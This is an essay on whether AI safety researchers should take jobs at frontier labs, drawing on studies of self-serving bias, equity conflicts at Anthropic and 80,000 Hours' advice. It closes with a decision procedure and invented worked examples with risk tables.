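In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) tested whether knowing which side you are on biases how you read the evidence. Pairs of students read the same documents from a real case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000, with one student playing the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what the judge would award and could earn a bonus for accuracy. When students learned their roles before reading, the motorcyclists' guesses averaged about $18,600 higher than the drivers'. When they learned their roles after reading, the gap was about $6,900. A researcher who first studies the arguments about AI risk after receiving a job offer resembles the students who knew their roles before reading.

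Even an imagined interest can bias judgment. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes a study in which 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting decisions. Those who imagined that the company had hired them were on average 30% more likely to approve its accounts than those who imagined working for somebody else.

A researcher can also easily find a reason to take an attractive job, because there are so many considerations to choose from. In *Constructed Criteria*, Uhlmann and Cohen (2005) asked people to assess applicants for police chief, some of whom were streetwise and others well educated. When the applicant was a man, people tended to decide that the job needed whichever quality he had. Similarly, a recruit who said last year that a lab's caution mattered most might decide, after getting an offer from a careless lab, that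 learning matters more.

Nobody has run these experiments on lab recruits, and the stakes in them were small, so the exact figures don't carry over.

Colleagues may not correct a researcher who misjudges a job. Suppose a job is slightly harmful, and 100 qualified people judge it independently. Seventy see that it is harmful and turn it down, while 30 wrongly think it is good and accept. All 30 work among people who agree with them, and may take this as confirmation. A nonprofit whose staff have all turned down labs has the same problem in reverse. In 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice*, one expert said that lab staff tend to hold or develop the view that alignment will be fairly easy, and guessed that this was largely due to motivated reasoning and conformity. Another could imagine somebody joining a lab to learn, making friends there and eventually dismissing the risk, without hearing any argument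 that would have convinced them before they joined. These are impressions, but both experts concluded that people at labs need regular contact with people elsewhere.

### Should safety staff hold equity?

Labs pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest (become the employee's own) after a set time. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, so he could say he no longer gained from raising its valuation.

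Carlsmith, by contrast, planned to accept shares in Anthropic, and he already owned shares in other companies that would benefit from AI. He said he would arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its shares lose value, but he acknowledged that some risk of distorted incentives would remain. One reader objected that someone who helps design Claude's character should make sure he won't lose a huge sum if he concludes that further training is unsafe.

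Carlsmith replied that the conflict was real and could do harm in two ways. Equity might distort his beliefs about what is safe, or he might see what was best for the world and still prefer the decision that made him richer. Refusing the equity would largely solve both problems, but he thought the sum was too large to turn down casually. He could donate some of it, and he also wanted security, freedom to choose later jobs and money to help his family. He decided to accept the equity for now, and to reconsider as he learned more or if his influence grew.

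He was also unsure what the general rule should be. If only safety staff gave up their equity, safety jobs would pay much less than capabilities jobs, and fewer good researchers would take them. A lab could make up the difference in cash, but safety staff might still avoid making trouble for fear of losing a high salary.

Another Anthropic employee thought equity barely affected their own decisions. They had made a legally binding pledge to give half of it to charity, and had perhaps never thought about its value when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. They thought social surroundings influence people far more. A reader replied that people aren't aware of everything that influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had grounds for doubt. Someone else thought that if friends distort judgement more than shares do, staff should refuse the shares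 and also plan for their friends' influence.

Pledging equity doesn't remove the conflict for someone who cares about the charity. The employee said that Anthropic adds three dollars for each dollar that its relatively early staff donate, on up to half their equity. If someone pledges shares worth $1 million and the company matches them in shares, the charity gets $4 million in shares and loses $2 million if the price halves. The employee replied that colleagues had pledged so much that the employee's own shares added very little to the altruistic reasons for wanting Anthropic to succeed. That is a good argument that giving up one person's equity would change little, but it also implies that much of the staff shares a bias towards the company's success, which no individual can remove.

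Being open about the conflict isn't enough either. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had advisers examine a jar of coins and suggest its value to people who had seen it only briefly. Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested an average of about $16. Those who earned more when the other person guessed high suggested about $20, or about $24 if they had to disclose this incentive. The people they advised didn't discount the advice enough to offset the higher suggestions.

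The case for refusing equity is strongest for staff who decide whether a model is safe to train or release, because owning equity could bias that decision. It is weaker for staff who mainly try to persuade colleagues. One reader suggested that colleagues might listen more to someone who would lose money alongside them.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours drew on three surveys of people it regards as experts when writing its guide to working at labs. For one, published as *Anonymous advice*, it asked 22 people whether somebody who wants to reduce the risk from AI should take a job that advances capabilities, and 11 replied. 80,000 Hours had chosen people it knew to have a range of views, so the answers show the range of informed opinion but not how common each view is.

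The experts differed a great deal. One said that nobody had a plan to stop advanced AI from destroying the world, so people should take jobs only where their work wouldn't push the frontier forward or reach the public. Another called it extremely irresponsible to speed up a lab because it seemed friendlier than its rivals. A third thought that people concerned about AI generally worry too much about speeding it up, since an engineer's effect is usually small and the skills and influence gained can easily outweigh it. An expert who cared most about trust between the big labs thought a capabilities job would be worth taking if the person could, without deception, lower by 1% one lab's estimate of the chance that another would betray it, though it is hard to see how anyone could measure that.

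Several of them thought seniority mattered. One would encourage junior people to take technical jobs, because they learn a lot and add little, but warned against senior jobs in fundraising or publicity. Another said people who hope to make a lab take the risk more seriously should join only in a very senior job.

The guide itself takes a middle position: a lab job suits people who understand the risks well, question things, can afford to leave, and are less sensitive than average to incentives and social pressure. It is hard to judge that last trait in oneself. 80,000 Hours also recommends judging a company by its large expenditures and the deals it signs, because most of its staff will sincerely believe in it.

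Even this advice is connected to the labs. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded 80,000 Hours' largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The guide discloses that she owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This doesn't show that the advice is biased, but a researcher should ask any adviser about such ties.

In September 2026 the guide on 80,000 Hours' website was still the August 2024 version, so it doesn't cover Anthropic's weakened safety policy or the attack on Hugging Face. The organisation's newer posts are more urgent. In October, 80,000 Hours (2026) told lab staff to check whether their current project was their best chance to delay recursive self-improvement or stop it going wrong, and to move immediately if it wasn't. The guide tells employees to spend almost all their working time doing their jobs well, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer,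 but Wiblin now wants them to object "loudly and clearly". The newer posts don't replace the guide's comparison of jobs and companies.

### A procedure

A researcher can limit self-deception by working through these steps in order, ideally before any lab makes an offer.

1. Name the main effect of the work in one sentence, without using the job title or the company's mission. "I would help train larger models" names an effect, but "I would help AI go well" doesn't.
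2. Compare the job with the best alternative that is really available. This may mean applying to a nonprofit or a government institute first, because a lab will usually look better than a job the researcher never wanted.
3. Estimate what the runner-up would do. The hiring manager may be willing to say how long the post has been open and how many other finalists were good enough.
4. Before joining, write down what would make you leave. The conditions should be events that somebody else can check, such as the company releasing a model that failed its own safety test. Give copies to two or three people outside the company.
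5. Arrange money and advice so that leaving stays possible. Live on what the alternative job would pay, and treat unvested shares as worth nothing. At least one adviser should be a person who would have turned the job down. Read the contract too, since *Several promising software engineers have asked me* warns that a lab may forbid staff to take important alignment discoveries elsewhere.
6. Review the decision with those advisers at fixed dates, perhaps every six months. If shares vest in large blocks, hold the review just after a block vests, when leaving costs least.

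### Two candidates

Ruth and Omar are invented examples. Ruth is a security engineer at a bank, and Omar trains large models at a start-up that is about to close. Each has offers from a careful lab, a careless lab and a nonprofit that tests models.

The main effect of Ruth's work would be to make models harder to steal. The careful lab has a strong security team and several good finalists. The careless lab has struggled to fill the post. Her estimates, in arbitrary units of risk per year, are:

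| | Careful lab | Careless lab | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Ruth would remove | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Risk the runner-up would remove | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Extra risk from making the employer stronger | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Net reduction in risk | 0.5 | 3 | 2 |

She would do her most valuable work at the careful lab, but somebody else would do nearly all of it anyway, so the careless lab comes out ahead on the runner-up estimate. Her choice depends on how far good security would help that lab to build dangerous models. If that help adds more than two units of risk, the nonprofit is better. Reasonable people could disagree about this even if they agreed about everything else, because a lab that can protect its models may also win customers who would otherwise have stayed away.

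If Ruth joins the careless lab, she could write down that she will leave after nine months if her team doesn't have the power to restrict access to the models. Without that power, she would be unlikely to remove the eight units she expected to.

Omar's work would mainly produce more powerful models sooner. He thinks that at the careful lab, the job would add four units of risk by speeding up AI and remove three by keeping that lab ahead of the careless one. At the careless lab, he thinks both effects would add risk, for a total of seven units.

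| | Careful lab | Careless lab | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the job on risk | adds 1 | adds 7 | removes 1 |
| Share the runner-up would achieve | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Omar's own effect | adds 0.1 | adds 0.7 | removes 0.8 |

Accounting for the runner-up reduces the harm Omar would do at either lab, but doesn't turn it into a benefit. He should choose the nonprofit unless the careful lab is much more careful than he thinks. Suppose keeping that lab ahead removes six units instead of three. The job then removes two units overall, but Omar's own share is only 0.2, which is still less than he would achieve at the nonprofit. He would do more good at the lab only if he were also so hard to replace that more than 40% of the job's effect was his own.

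A person who believes both things could reasonably advise Omar to join the careful lab, while someone who doubts either would recommend the nonprofit. The argument that junior staff learn more than they contribute doesn't help him much, because he already knows how to train models. If he wants the lab's salary, he should write that down as a separate reason, as Carlsmith did, because otherwise it may bias his estimate of how careful the lab is.

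### Does the procedure just produce excuses?

Ruth and Omar could each reach a different answer by changing one or two numbers. A sceptic could therefore say that someone who has already chosen a job will adjust the estimates until they support that choice, and end up more confident than before.

Some evidence suggests that certain procedures reduce this danger. In Uhlmann and Cohen's study, the bias towards men disappeared when people committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) returned to the motorcycle case in *Creating Convergence* and found that warning students about self-serving bias did nothing to close the gap between the two sides' guesses. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the gap from about $21,800 to $4,700, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

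A researcher should therefore write out the best case against the option they prefer. An adviser could also fill in the estimates without knowing which option the researcher prefers. This works less well for somebody who already has an offer, and worse still for somebody who has worked at a lab for years. Even they can write down predictions that later events could contradict. If Ruth still can't restrict access to the models after nine months, the people who hold copies of her conditions will be able to see that, even if she changes her estimates. The sceptic is right about Omar if he can't name any fact that would have made him turn a lab down.
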